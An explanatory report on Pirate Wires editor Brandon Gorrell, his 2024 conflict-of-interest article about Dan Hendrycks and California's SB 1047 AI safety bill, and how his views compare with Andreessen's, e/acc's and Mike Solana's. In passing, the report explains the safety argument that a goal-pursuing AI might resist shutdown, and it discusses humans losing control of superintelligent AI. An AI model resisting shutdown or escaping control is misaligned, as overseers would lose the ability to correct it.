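# Brandon Gorrell and the techno-optimist case against AI safety politics

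## Who is Brandon Gorrell, and what is Pirate Wires?

Brandon Gorrell is a writer and editor who has been managing editor of Pirate Wires, an American media company that covers technology, politics and culture and openly sides with the technology industry. He figures in the debate over artificial intelligence because of one article, *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* (2024). The article is about SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, and the interests of Dan Hendrycks, one of the bill's main advocates. Hendrycks leads the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, an AI security company, and Gorrell suggested that Hendrycks could profit if the bill became law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

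One article is limited evidence of anyone's politics. The opinions of the outlet that published it may help fill the gaps, but how far it is fair to attribute them to Gorrell depends on what he did there and what kind of outlet it is.

### Gorrell's roles

Reletter, a directory of email newsletters, lists Gorrell as "managing editor at Pirate Wires" in an entry for *The White Pill* from about September 2023. The entry also names him as one of the newsletter's writers, along with River Page, Nick Russo and Owen Lewis. A managing editor usually assigns, edits and schedules other people's work, so Gorrell may well have contributed to pieces published under someone else's name, but an outsider can't tell which ones or how much.

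The White Pill is the company's cheerful newsletter, named after internet slang for a reason for hope. It began around April 2023, since its 26th issue, *The Possibility of a Warp Drive Narrows* (2023), marked its six-month anniversary on 7 October. An early issue, *The NASA UFO Conference* (2023), described the newsletter as a weekly roundup of developments in space, energy, engineering, computing, artificial intelligence and medicine. Pirate Wires lists Gorrell as the author of the warp-drive issue and at least two others: number 24, built around an interview with the Mars-settlement advocate Robert Zubrin, and number 39, on 3D-printing metal in orbit.

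AI appears in these issues as one more field where good things are happening. The warp-drive issue had an item about opening the "black box" of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to work out what goes on inside them. Many AI safety researchers work on that problem, but a news item in a roundup is weak evidence of what its writer thinks about risk. The newsletter took a clearer position a month earlier in *Teach Kids GPT* (2023), which supported teaching schoolchildren to use the technology. Its writers stated this view as "we" and didn't attribute it to any individual.

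Gorrell's article on SB 1047 ran in a different newsletter, The Industry, which covers the business of technology. It launched on 9 August 2023 with a note to engineers, entrepreneurs and investors. *Tech's Warm Summer Breeze* (2023) says that people who "genuinely hate tech" run the tech press, and offers news from a team that doesn't. The note is unsigned and written in the first person, so this view can be attributed to the newsletter but not with certainty to Gorrell.

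It is unclear whether Gorrell still works at Pirate Wires. He was managing editor in September 2023 and was still writing for the outlet in July 2024. A September 2025 list of its editors includes Blake Dodge, Riley Nork, Harris Sockel, G.B. Rango and Ashley Rindsberg, but not Gorrell. Such lists can be outdated or incomplete, so his absence is only weak evidence that he left.

### Solana's company

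Mike Solana founded Pirate Wires and is its editor-in-chief. Founders Fund, a venture capital firm, also lists him as its chief marketing officer. Venture capital firms make money by buying stakes in young companies, mostly in technology, and selling those stakes later at a profit.

Solana started Pirate Wires as a one-man newsletter in the summer of 2020. In a Pirate Wires post about the launch of its website, he describes watching San Francisco "crumble" during the pandemic and disagreeing with nearly everything he read about it. The audience grew, he hired writers and editors, and he eventually moved the publication off Substack, a newsletter platform in which he disclosed that he was an investor. By then it had four lines of coverage: The White Pill; The Industry; Dolores Park, on San Francisco politics; and the flagship, which carries features, guest posts and his own letter. The company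 has since added The Grey Pill, whose first issue covered the AI company Anthropic and Democrats' dislike of AI.

Subscriptions, at $20 a month or $120 a year, fund most of Pirate Wires. Solana presents the paywall as a matter of principle. He argues that writing for advertising revenue means writing for social media algorithms, which makes everything sound the same. In *We Are the Media Now*, an essay from early July 2024, he says he raised a round of financing 18 months earlier, around the start of 2023. Founders Fund and its co-founder Peter Thiel have invested in Pirate Wires, which also has advertisers, including the betting market Polymarket.

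That essay is also the frankest statement of what Pirate Wires is for. Solana thinks the technology industry needs a "counterpoint" to a hostile press. He asks people in the industry to help supply it by buying subscriptions for their friends and bringing their scoops to him instead of to "journalists who hate you". He promises to defend them when others malign them unjustly. He also argues that declaring a bias earns readers' trust, which is at least coherent. *Techno-Optimistic Media*, published in Packy McCormick's investment newsletter Not Boring, makes much the same case, arguing that the new pro-technology outlets are openly biased and that everyone else is biased too, whether they admit it or not.

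Longreads' *Inside the Broletariat Revolution* (2024), which recommends a Business Insider report by Zoë Bernard, put Pirate Wires among a crop of podcasts and publications that let technology billionaires tell their own story now that they no longer enjoyed flattering coverage. The piece appeared on 1 August 2024, less than two weeks after Gorrell's article. Its hostile description fits Solana's appeal to the industry quite well, but fits some of Pirate Wires' reporting less well. Solana points to critical coverage of Google, Apple and Facebook, and to a story that challenged the fashionable idea that venture capitalists were swinging to Donald Trump by showing that their donations had barely moved.

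### Reading an interested publisher

These ties are relevant to the credibility of a Pirate Wires article about SB 1047. Venture investors were among the bill's most prominent opponents, including the firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator (Fortune, 2024). Pirate Wires' founder works for a venture firm, and many of its readers are in the same business, so the publication had its own reasons to welcome a story that embarrassed the bill's sponsors.

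The publisher's interests don't make the story wrong. Anyone can use company websites and recordings to check who co-founded which company and whether a senator or a lobbying group approached the other first. Those interests matter more for the choice of target and for any inference from "he could benefit" to why he acted. Readers can judge the facts on the evidence, but they have reason to be more cautious in accepting claims about his motives.

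Gorrell's article is about a conflict of interest, but, somewhat awkwardly, the full version doesn't tell readers that Pirate Wires' founder, Solana, works in venture capital. Pirate Wires has been more open at other times. When it reported in December 2024 on alleged dirty tricks by Kalshi, a rival of Polymarket, it told readers that Polymarket was an advertiser. Solana says the company is fully independent of its Silicon Valley backers.

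The paywall causes a more practical problem, because anyone who read only the free part of Gorrell's article, or a summary by someone who had, saw the accusation without Hendrycks's replies. The Pirate Wires (2024) preview, dated 19 July, stops after three bullet points and the opening paragraph. Another copy stops at the same place and asks for an email address. It is dated 19 June, which must be a mistake, because Gorrell describes Hendrycks testifying on 2 July. The rest of the article contains the replies and two editor's notes, one correcting an error about the bill and the other adding a step to the sequence of events.

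For the same reason, it is hard to be sure how much Gorrell has written. Old newsletter issues survive mainly as titles, dates and opening lines, so there may be more signed comment on AI behind the paywall than the public record shows.

### The vocabulary of the dispute

People who argue about SB 1047, and about the technology industry's politics generally, lean on a few terms that need defining.

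Techno-optimism is the view that technology and markets are the main source of human progress and that slowing them does more harm than good. Its best-known statement is a 2023 manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz. Trae Stephens of Founders Fund has called Pirate Wires techno-optimist, but Solana declines the label. He says he values technology and business "at the conceptual level" and criticises both all the time.

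Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants technology, especially AI, developed as fast as possible. *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic history in The New Atlantis, traces it to a May 2022 tweet by "Beff Jezos", whom Forbes later identified as Guillaume Verdon. The name is a jab at effective altruism, and followers call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists. The movement's founders have nonetheless said they support work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human welfare. They object to fear as the main guide to policy.

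Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and it has become a major source of money for work on AI risk. For example, Fortune reported that CAIS's funders include Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to the movement. In Silicon Valley, the name can also be a put-down. When Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, was shown a list of EA-linked groups that supported SB 1047, he replied, "EA just doing EA things."

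An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if everyone survived it. In May 2023 CAIS published a statement warning of the "risk of extinction from AI", and leading figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it.

A moral panic is public alarm out of proportion to the actual threat, which campaigners and the press help to spread. The textbook case is the uproar in British newspapers in 1964 over seaside scuffles between two youth subcultures, the mods and the rockers. In the AI debate, using the phrase often means assuming that the threat is small, which is the point in dispute. The New Atlantis points out that, unlike in the older cases, many of the people alarmed about AI are the technologists themselves.

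Regulatory capture is the shaping of regulation to serve a private interest instead of the public. For example, a licensing board that includes established tradesmen might keep finding new reasons to turn newcomers away. Critics of AI regulation often accuse the largest AI companies of courting government so that rules will burden their smaller rivals. Gorrell instead suspected the head of a nonprofit and a small startup, so evidence for one accusation is not necessarily evidence for the other.

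### Whose opinion is it?

Only one of those six terms, effective altruism, appears in Gorrell's article. Gorrell mentions that CAIS believes AI could cause human extinction but doesn't say whether that belief is reasonable. "Regulatory capture" is a fair name for what Gorrell suspected, but the term isn't in the article.

Details like this are easy to lose because Pirate Wires ran several similar pieces on SB 1047. Sanjana Friedman published a "cheat sheet" on the bill two days before Gorrell's article came out, and Gorrell's readers got a link to the outlet's backgrounder on it. A harsher piece, *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, contrasts Congress with the "ideological monoculture" of Sacramento and directs readers to the outlet's earlier reporting on Hendrycks. Nothing shows that Gorrell wrote it. *The Ethos of the Divine Age*, by Nadia Asparouhova and the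 pseudonymous e/acc founder "bayeslord", calls for accelerating civilisation. It appears between two of Gorrell's newsletters in the Pirate Wires catalogue, but that doesn't show that Gorrell endorses any of it.

This report therefore attributes a view to Gorrell only if he said it or published it under his name. Solana's opinions, including those in his essay on OpenAI, are attributed to Solana, and unsigned newsletters to the outlet. This rule probably understates how much Gorrell, as managing editor, agreed with what the publication printed, since people seldom spend years editing work they find absurd. But the alternative would be to guess on several points. There is no known signed text in which Gorrell calls AI safety a moral panic, dismisses the risk of extinction or declares support for e/acc.

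## What did Gorrell argue about California's AI safety bill, and did it hold up?

Gorrell argued that Dan Hendrycks had worked on a bill that could bring customers to his own company. Whether Gorrell was right depends largely on what the bill would have required AI developers to do and buy, and those requirements changed several times in 2024.

### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. When Gorrell's article came out on 19 July, the current version was the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as amended on 3 July. It applied to "covered models", meaning AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, plus some models that developers made by retraining those. No such model was known to exist yet, according to the California Assembly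 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to specify which tests and results would give "reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk of a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass deaths from a biological weapon and a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause such harm and put safeguards in place.

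Separately, from 1 January 2028, developers of covered models would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with these requirements. The auditor would report on the steps the developer had taken, any breaches, and the company's internal controls. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would review developers' annual certifications and issue guidance on safety standards and auditing.

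An earlier draft would have had the Division accredit auditors for three years at a time and required developers to get a certificate from one of them. The 3 July amendments dropped this, which probably explains why Gorrell first wrote that the Division could designate auditors. He may have been working from a text that was two weeks out of date. An editor's note in Pirate Wires later corrected the article to say only that the bill allowed third-party audits and "compliance partners". The correction weakens his case a little, because a well-connected company has more to gain when the state picks the auditors than when developers can hire whom they like.

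Legislators amended the bill again in August after talks with industry. They scrapped the Division, as Tech Policy Press recorded, and dropped criminal penalties for perjury. But the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), moved the first audits forward by two years, to 1 January 2026, and required the state's Government Operations Agency to write rules for them. It also kept a supervisory Board of Frontier Models, enlarged it from five members to nine, and barred members from having a financial interest in anything the board regulated. The market that worried Gorrell would therefore have arrived sooner than under the version he wrote about.

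### Who wrote the bill?

Gorrell's account begins with Wiener contacting CAIS, and it draws on a May 2024 podcast interview with Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the CAIS Action Fund. Calvin said that CAIS set up the Fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept asking it for help. CAIS is a charity, and US tax law limits how much lobbying charities can do. Calvin said that Wiener had put out a statement of intent in mid-2023 and then asked the Fund and the other co-sponsors to help add detail to it.

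A second editor's note covers the order of events. After the article appeared, Calvin told Pirate Wires that the Fund was created after Wiener "approached us about being a co-sponsor". The editors then settled on a sequence in which Wiener contacted CAIS, CAIS set up the Fund, and Wiener asked the Fund to co-sponsor. That doesn't quite match Calvin's remark, which seems to put the request before the Fund existed, but in both versions the senator made the first approach. Gorrell, to his credit, reported this, even though it counts against the idea that a company founder went looking for a politician to pass a law for him.

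Gorrell's next claim, that the Fund "in all but name" wrote the bill, goes further than his evidence. It is well documented only that the Fund helped to write it. When the podcast's host asked Calvin who wrote the bill, Calvin said that the Fund had given technical advice and that Wiener and his staff had made the final decisions on what went in. Gorrell quoted this and moved on, remarking that it might be a matter of semantics. Calvin had a reason to play down his employer's part, and in California a bill's sponsors are outside groups that often do much of the drafting. But the Fund was one of three sponsors of SB 1047, along with Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, credits all three with many of its specifics in a history of it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He traces one large piece, a public computing cluster called CalCompute,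 to Economic Security California Action.

The evidence about Hendrycks himself is even weaker. Gorrell said that he "appears to have been deeply involved" at every stage, citing two facts. Shortly after Wiener introduced the bill, Hendrycks posted a long thread explaining and defending it, with a link to a page where the Fund urged people to contact their legislators. On 2 July he testified for it before the state's Judiciary Committee. Both are public advocacy for a bill that already existed. Hendrycks ran the Fund's parent organisation, so it would be surprising if he had no part in the drafting, but Gorrell cited no document or witness to show it. In his last paragraph, Gorrell nevertheless dropped the word "appears" and wrote that Hendrycks, as Gray Swan's co-founder, "helped draft the regulation that governs it".

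Gorrell also put Open Philanthropy's grants to CAIS at about $10 million. The grants don't support the charge that Hendrycks stood to make money, since grants to a charity don't give its director a stake in a company.

### What Gray Swan stood to gain

After working in secret, Gray Swan announced itself on Tuesday 16 July, three days before the article. It had two products, Shade, which tests AI models for weaknesses, and Cygnet, a language model built to resist misuse. Its website listed Hendrycks as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor". These facts are well established, but the rest of Gorrell's argument is a forecast, and he worded it as one. In the article's opening summary, he wrote that the company's tools "seem positioned" to supply the data that audits would need. In the body, he wrote that they "may be positioned" to capture some of the demand and that Hendrycks "could stand to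 benefit".

The forecast was reasonable, and the bill supports it better than Gorrell realised. He focused on the audits, which weren't due until 2028, but the duty to test models applied before training and again before release, without that delay. A developer that had to name specific tests, run them and defend the results might well have bought a product like Shade.

SB 1047 might have helped Gray Swan, but it would have been an odd basis for the company's business. The bill's $100 million threshold meant that it would have covered only a handful of very rich companies, which can afford to build their own tests. Gray Swan said that it wanted to sell to AI developers of every size.

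Gorrell also cited Gray Swan's contract with the UK government, worth about £129,000, for work on "robust safeguards and offensive cyber capability measurement". He argued that the contract brought the company close to British regulators, so it could sponsor a similar law in the UK and profit from that one too. He offered no evidence that anyone planned this. The contract is at least as good evidence that Gray Swan could find customers without a law forcing them to buy.

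He also thought Hendrycks might gain "outsized power over the AI sector" by setting safety standards and controlling how they were enforced. This is the weakest part of the article. The July bill had the Frontier Model Division issue standards, under a board chosen by the governor and the legislature, and left enforcement mainly to the attorney general. Developers did have to consider guidance from "other reputable standard-setting organizations", so an outside group could have had some influence. A testing product can also become a standard because everyone uses it. But that kind of influence is fairly ordinary, and Gray Swan could have controlled enforcement only if the state had given it a role that the bill didn't.

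### Hendrycks's replies

The accusation was circulating before Gorrell published it. Hendrycks answered it on X on 17 July, and Gorrell quoted his answers in the article.

Hendrycks's main point was that there are two kinds of audit. An accounting firm such as PricewaterhouseCoopers checks whether a company did what it said it would do, while a technical auditor judges whether the company's testing was good enough. He said that SB 1047 required the first kind and that Gray Swan had no plans to offer it. He added that he was only an adviser and wasn't involved in any such work, at Gray Swan or elsewhere.

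The text of the bill mostly supports Hendrycks. Developers had to write their protocols so that an outsider could "readily ascertain" whether they had followed them, which an accounting firm could check. But the auditor also had to assess compliance with the whole section, including the duty to choose tests sufficient to give reasonable assurance. It is hard to see how anyone could do that without some opinion about whether the tests were any good. The two kinds of audit were therefore less distinct than he suggested.

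Gorrell called the replies "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst". His best point was that a firm like PwC can only audit data that somebody has already collected, and the developer would need something like Gray Swan's Shade to collect it. Hendrycks had denied that Gray Swan would sell audits, but the more plausible worry was that it could profit from the bill by selling developers the tools they needed to pass audits.

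Gorrell's remaining complaints add little. He noted that Hendrycks called himself an "advisor" when his title was grander, which is fair but minor. He also noted that Hendrycks denied only that he intended or planned to offer audits and didn't rule it out, but it's hard to see what more a founder could say about the future, short of a promise from the company.

### Did the divestment answer the charge?

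That promise came on 25 July, six days after the article. In a statement on its website, Gray Swan (2024) said that it took no position on SB 1047, that it was not and would not become a compliance auditing company, and that its business model didn't depend on the bill. It also announced that, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict", Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity.

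It is unclear how much Gorrell contributed to this, because other people had made the same accusation and the company didn't mention his article. When Fortune (2024) described the episode that November, it attributed the accusation to unnamed critics, who said the bill would require companies to use auditing tools. The bill would have required them to hire auditors, so the accusation had become simpler and less accurate as it spread.

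Once he divested, Hendrycks could no longer profit from Gray Swan's sales, which answers the charge about money from that point on. The divestment also makes greed a less likely explanation for his support of the bill, since someone who backed it to make his stake more valuable would have had little reason to give the stake up. But by late July the stake had become an embarrassment to the bill, which limits what the divestment shows about his motives. Gray Swan also didn't disclose what the stake was worth, so the sacrifice may have been large or small.

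Hendrycks's divestment also confirms that he had a financial interest in an AI safety company while he was campaigning for an AI safety law. Calling that an "appearance" of conflict is rather generous. A person can have a conflict of interest without doing anything wrong. A judge who owns shares in a company, for example, has a conflict in that company's case even if the ruling is fair. By that standard, Gorrell was right that there was a potential conflict, whatever Hendrycks's motives were.

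Hendrycks testified on 2 July, two weeks before Gray Swan went public. Gorrell doesn't say whether Hendrycks told the committee about his stake. If he didn't, legislators heard his testimony without knowing that he part-owned a business in the field, and giving up the stake three weeks later doesn't fix that. Gorrell would have made a stronger criticism by pursuing this question than by speculating about future sales.

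The divestment does little to address Gorrell's worry about power, because Hendrycks kept his advisory role and his influence at CAIS. But that worry was less well supported to begin with.

Alexander called Hendrycks "incorruptible" and wrote that he had given away about $20 million of equity in an AI company after "trolls" tried to turn it into a conflict of interest. After readers objected, Alexander added a correction saying that the Gray Swan stake was worth far less, and that the $20 million was equity in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which Hendrycks says he turned down. TIME also reported Hendrycks saying that he held no xAI equity and took a $1 annual salary from the company to avoid conflicts of interest. If that's accurate, refusing the xAI equity is better evidence about his motives than divesting from Gray Swan, because he gave up far more money. But the claim comes from Hendrycks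 himself, and Alexander based most of his account of the bill on anonymous sources who had supported it.

### The veto and the audit laws that followed

The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He didn't mention Hendrycks, Gray Swan or audits. Alexander thinks the stated reasons were a cover for pressure from technology industry donors, but even he doesn't suggest that the conflict-of-interest story played a part. There is no good evidence that Gorrell's article affected the outcome.

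Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, a narrower bill about transparency that for a while included audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *CalCompute* (2025), an analysis from that July, describes an amendment that would have required annual third-party audits of large developers from 2030. The committee chose the late date to give what it called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. Gorrell had warned about a compliance market a year earlier, but the legislators who wanted one thought that it still barely existed.

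By September 2025 legislators had removed the audits to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The same analysis lists SB 53's sponsors as Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, so the CAIS Action Fund was no longer a sponsor. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires large developers to publish a description of how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, though they can comply by reporting that they used none.

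California passed two laws regulating AI auditors in September 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one of them, SB 813, sets criteria for recognising independent organisations that verify AI systems. The other, AB 1405, orders the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out the audits the law covers. The reports of these laws don't describe any duty on the largest developers to hire an auditor, which SB 1047 would have imposed. A third law from the same month, SB 1119, does require operators of companion chatbots to have independent child safety audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

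All this makes Gray Swan's later business a poor test of Gorrell's argument. Even if every large developer were buying the company's tools in 2026, SB 1047 couldn't be the reason, since it never became law.

Lawmakers later addressed the general problem of conflicts of interest in AI safety work. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a July 2026 analysis of SB 813, describes a draft under which a state commission would weigh "conflicts of interest that impair independence" when deciding whether to suspend an auditor. But the draft defined an auditor as someone who conducts audits for others, so the definition would not have covered a company that only sold testing tools to developers, which is what Gorrell expected Gray Swan to do.

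## How close is Gorrell to Andreessen and effective accelerationism?

Gorrell wrote at least one other piece under his own name that touches on AI risk, and it puts him a little closer to Andreessen than his SB 1047 article does. But it is only a few lines in a newsletter, and he isn't known to have said under his own name whether AI development should speed up, which is what Andreessen and e/acc care about most.

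### Gorrell on "AI doomerism"

Issue 33 of The White Pill has Gorrell's name at the top and bottom. It is undated, but its news places it around December 2023. In *Reject Doomerism!!*, Gorrell wrote in one item among dozens that there was "a lot of AI doomerism out there", especially the idea that humans might lose control of a superintelligent AI, or even of an AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as a person). He then passed on a "simple solution" from a group called AI Optimism, in which each generation of controllable AI would help control the next. He quoted the group's view that this could "continue indefinitely" and called its piece worth reading.

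Gorrell once used the word "doomerism" under his own name, which suggested that people exaggerate the danger of losing control of AI, since people use the word for fears they think are overblown. But he also called the danger a problem and recommended a solution very like one that AI safety researchers were already working on. In July 2023 OpenAI had announced a team that would build an AI system to do alignment research and use it to help align more powerful systems. OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to this, which suggests that it didn't think the problem was simple. The plan works only if each generation can reliably check a successor more capable than itself. If one generation misses a flaw in the next, the flawed system has to check the one after that.

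Pirate Wires advertises The White Pill to people "in need of doomscrolling rehab", so it was unlikely to run a gloomy item about AI, and one of its other writers may have drafted this one. But the byline is Gorrell's, and another item in the issue mentions "Robert Zubrin and I", which matches the interview in issue 24, so it seems fair to hold him to the item's claims.

The same issue is better evidence of his attitude to technology in general. Gorrell welcomed new American rules that would treat fusion energy more like particle accelerators than nuclear fission, and hoped that fusion could avoid "the regulatory problems that have stymied fission". He was delighted by a company that reads nearly all of an embryo's genome before implantation, and mentioned no ethical objections.

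Other White Pill comments on AI are harder to attribute. In the eighth issue, from June 2023, Pirate Wires (2023) promised readers "some really cool AI products" that had arrived "to the bizarre chagrin of haters". The introduction has no byline, so the sneer can be attributed only to the outlet. No other signed or recorded comment by Gorrell on AI risk, Andreessen or e/acc has been found, though his social media posts and the paywalled archive may well contain some.

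### Andreessen's case

Andreessen made his argument in two essays, and the second depends on the first. In June 2023 he published "Why AI Will Save the World", which Meyer (2023) called a "screed" in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Andreessen predicts that AI will make people better at almost everything they do, with a patient tutor for every child and a capable assistant for every scientist. He calls the fear of AI a moral panic, like the panics that greeted many earlier inventions. He concedes that a panic can begin with a legitimate concern, but thinks it inflates the concern until people can no longer deal with it sensibly.

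He thinks it is a category error to believe that AI will decide to kill everyone. He describes AI as mathematics and code that people build, own and control. Evolution hasn't given it a drive to survive, so he sees no reason why it would want anyone dead. He also complains that people who predict catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis. Safety researchers usually reply that the danger doesn't depend on AI wanting things as animals do. A system that pursues a goal might resist shutdown because it can't reach the goal once it is switched off.

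To explain who spreads the panic, Andreessen uses an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, profited from the same bans, which removed legal competition. In the AI debate, Andreessen's "Baptists" sincerely believe the technology is dangerous. His "bootleggers" are mainly chief executives who want the government to protect them from startups and from open-source software, which anyone can use and modify. He expects the bootleggers to get their way, with the Baptists giving them moral cover. He also suspects that some apparent Baptists are really bootleggers, because universities, think tanks or campaign groups pay them to warn about AI.

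That last suspicion is the closest Andreessen comes to Gorrell's argument about Hendrycks, who in Andreessen's terms would be a Baptist with a financial stake in regulation. But Andreessen adds that attacking people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments need an answer on the merits. He spends much of the essay trying to give one, which Gorrell's SB 1047 article doesn't attempt.

Andreessen (October 2023) went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, claiming that slowing AI down will cause deaths. He expects AI to prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, so he holds anyone who delays it responsible for the deaths it would have prevented, which he calls a form of murder.

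Delaying AI can lead to more deaths, but whether it does so on balance depends on how dangerous AI is. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent 5% of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 3 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would save just as many lives in expectation if it cut the risk of human extinction by about 0.04 percentage points, or one chance in 2,700. Andreessen can ignore that benefit because he thinks the risk is practically zero, but someone who puts it at even 1% can't. His case for speed therefore depends on his earlier argument that AI isn't dangerous, and Gorrell can write a few lines about "doomerism" without accepting either argument.

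### What e/acc adds

The founders of e/acc also want AI to move fast, but they start from physics. Their manifesto, quoted in Santiago Cortés's *E/acc rising*, describes the universe as "an optimization process creating life which constantly expands". Drawing on the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total disorder of an isolated system never falls, they argue that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to organise itself to capture and use more of it. In their view, life does this well, and intelligence and markets do it better. They conclude that "technocapitalism", in which technology and markets drive each other's growth, "cannot be stopped".

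This has two problems. Something isn't good just because nature tends toward it, since cancers also grow by capturing energy. And if nothing can stop technocapitalism, it's hard to see why it needs a movement to defend it from "decels". The founders could reply that growth is inevitable only in the long run and people can still delay it. But then they need to show that the delay does harm, which brings them back to Andreessen's argument about lives.

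Andreessen has embraced effective accelerationism (e/acc). He called the Beff Jezos account a "patron saint of techno-optimism", according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). Verdon, who runs the account, wants AGI to arrive quickly and to stay beyond the control of any single company or government. He also has a commercial interest in AI, since his startup, Extropic, raised about $14 million to develop a new kind of chip for running it. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, Molly White dismisses both e/acc and effective altruism as a "thin philosophical veneer" on Silicon Valley's usual impulses. She may be right about why the ideas caught on there, but that doesn't settle whether either movement is right about AI.

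### Solana and the OpenAI board

Solana is easier to place than Gorrell because he has written about AI risk at length. His best-known piece on it, *OpenAI, the Complete Story*, covers the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back. Solana blames the firing on a "decel cult". He calls effective altruists "a kind of doomsday cult" that worships an evil AI god, and describes their fear of AI as a faith for atheists.

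Along with the insults, Solana offers two explanations for what the board did. The first is conflict of interest. Solana says two directors had ties to Open Philanthropy, whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had also invested in OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. A third director had founded a company with a competing product. The second is status. The directors owned no shares in OpenAI, so Solana thinks they wanted the approval of other effective altruists. These explanations don't fit together very well, because in the first the directors serve a rival's financial interests, and in the second money doesn't motivate them. Solana has no direct evidence for either. He even allows that, if we take two of the directors at their word, they "really do just think they're saving the world".

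Gorrell's article, published eight months later, is structured similarly. It focuses on a conflict of interest and treats Open Philanthropy's money as background, but its language is far milder. In Pirate Wires, Gorrell described CAIS only as "closely associated with Effective Altruism", while Solana used the word "cult".

Solana and Andreessen don't entirely agree either. Solana says Altman supported regulation to appease the effective altruists around him. On Andreessen's theory, a chief executive who asks for regulation is probably a bootlegger, using sincere believers in regulation to keep out competitors.

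At the end of his essay, Solana questions the technology industry's support for Microsoft. The company had offered Altman a job during the crisis, and much of the industry was rooting for it to take over OpenAI's work. Solana asks what it would mean for censorship and competition if one giant company with close ties to Washington controlled such a powerful technology. He puts the question to the anonymous "utopian" posters who say they are building a good god, a description that sounds a lot like e/acc, and wonders whether the industry has a cult of its own. He asks "why were we cheering?" even though he decides that Microsoft would "probably" have been better than the board.

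Solana had raised a related doubt in an earlier letter, *Chaos (A Future History of Artificial Intelligence)*. He thought the AI of the time was nowhere near advanced enough to bring about heaven or hell by accident, but he complained that nobody in the field had a coherent plan for it beyond building it. He expected massive disruption "to no particular end", whereas e/acc's founders treat growth itself as the plan. Pirate Wires' flagship letter returned to this complaint in July 2025 with *Age of Balls*, which attacks a companion chatbot from xAI. The summary above the letter blames "the absence of a future vision" for paving technology's road to hell.

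### Four claims compared

Four claims often travel together in arguments against AI safety politics, but a person can hold any one of them without the others.

| Claim | Andreessen | e/acc | Solana | Gorrell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is exaggerated | Yes, AI has no motive to kill | Yes, and fear is a bad guide | Yes, at least for the AI of 2023 | Suggests it in one newsletter item |
| Its advocates are self-interested | Some are, mainly executives | Not a central claim | Yes, for money or status | Suspects it of Hendrycks |
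| Regulation does harm | Yes, it shields big companies from competition | Yes, it slows growth | Worries about giants allied with government | Reports that critics of SB 1047 think so |
| AI should go faster | Yes, because delay costs lives | Yes, because growth is good in itself | Opposes "decels" but asks what AI is for | No known view |

Gorrell comes closest to Andreessen on self-interest, the subject of his July 2024 article. But Gorrell accused one man with one company, whereas Andreessen described a whole movement.

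Gorrell wrote in Pirate Wires that critics found SB 1047 "impractical and likely to throttle innovation". He linked to the outlet's own backgrounder and didn't include any supporter's argument for the bill as policy. He probably agreed with the critics, particularly given his remark about nuclear fission. Andreessen shares his view of fission and blames excessive caution for holding it back. But Gorrell was pleased that fusion got its own rules, so he evidently doesn't object to all regulation.

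Gorrell has least in common with Andreessen and e/acc on the other two claims. In the July article, he doesn't dispute CAIS's belief in extinction risk, and the newsletter item is about losing control of AI and doesn't mention extinction. Neither piece calls for faster development. Someone who wanted AI to slow down could have written nearly all of the July article, since people who worry about AI have good reason to want its safety testers to be independent.

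Gorrell does share all the others' concern that a few people could end up controlling AI. Gorrell worried about Hendrycks, Andreessen about a cartel, Verdon about a single company or government, and Solana about Microsoft. Many AI safety advocates have the same concern, so having it doesn't make anyone an accelerationist.

### Do the labels fit?

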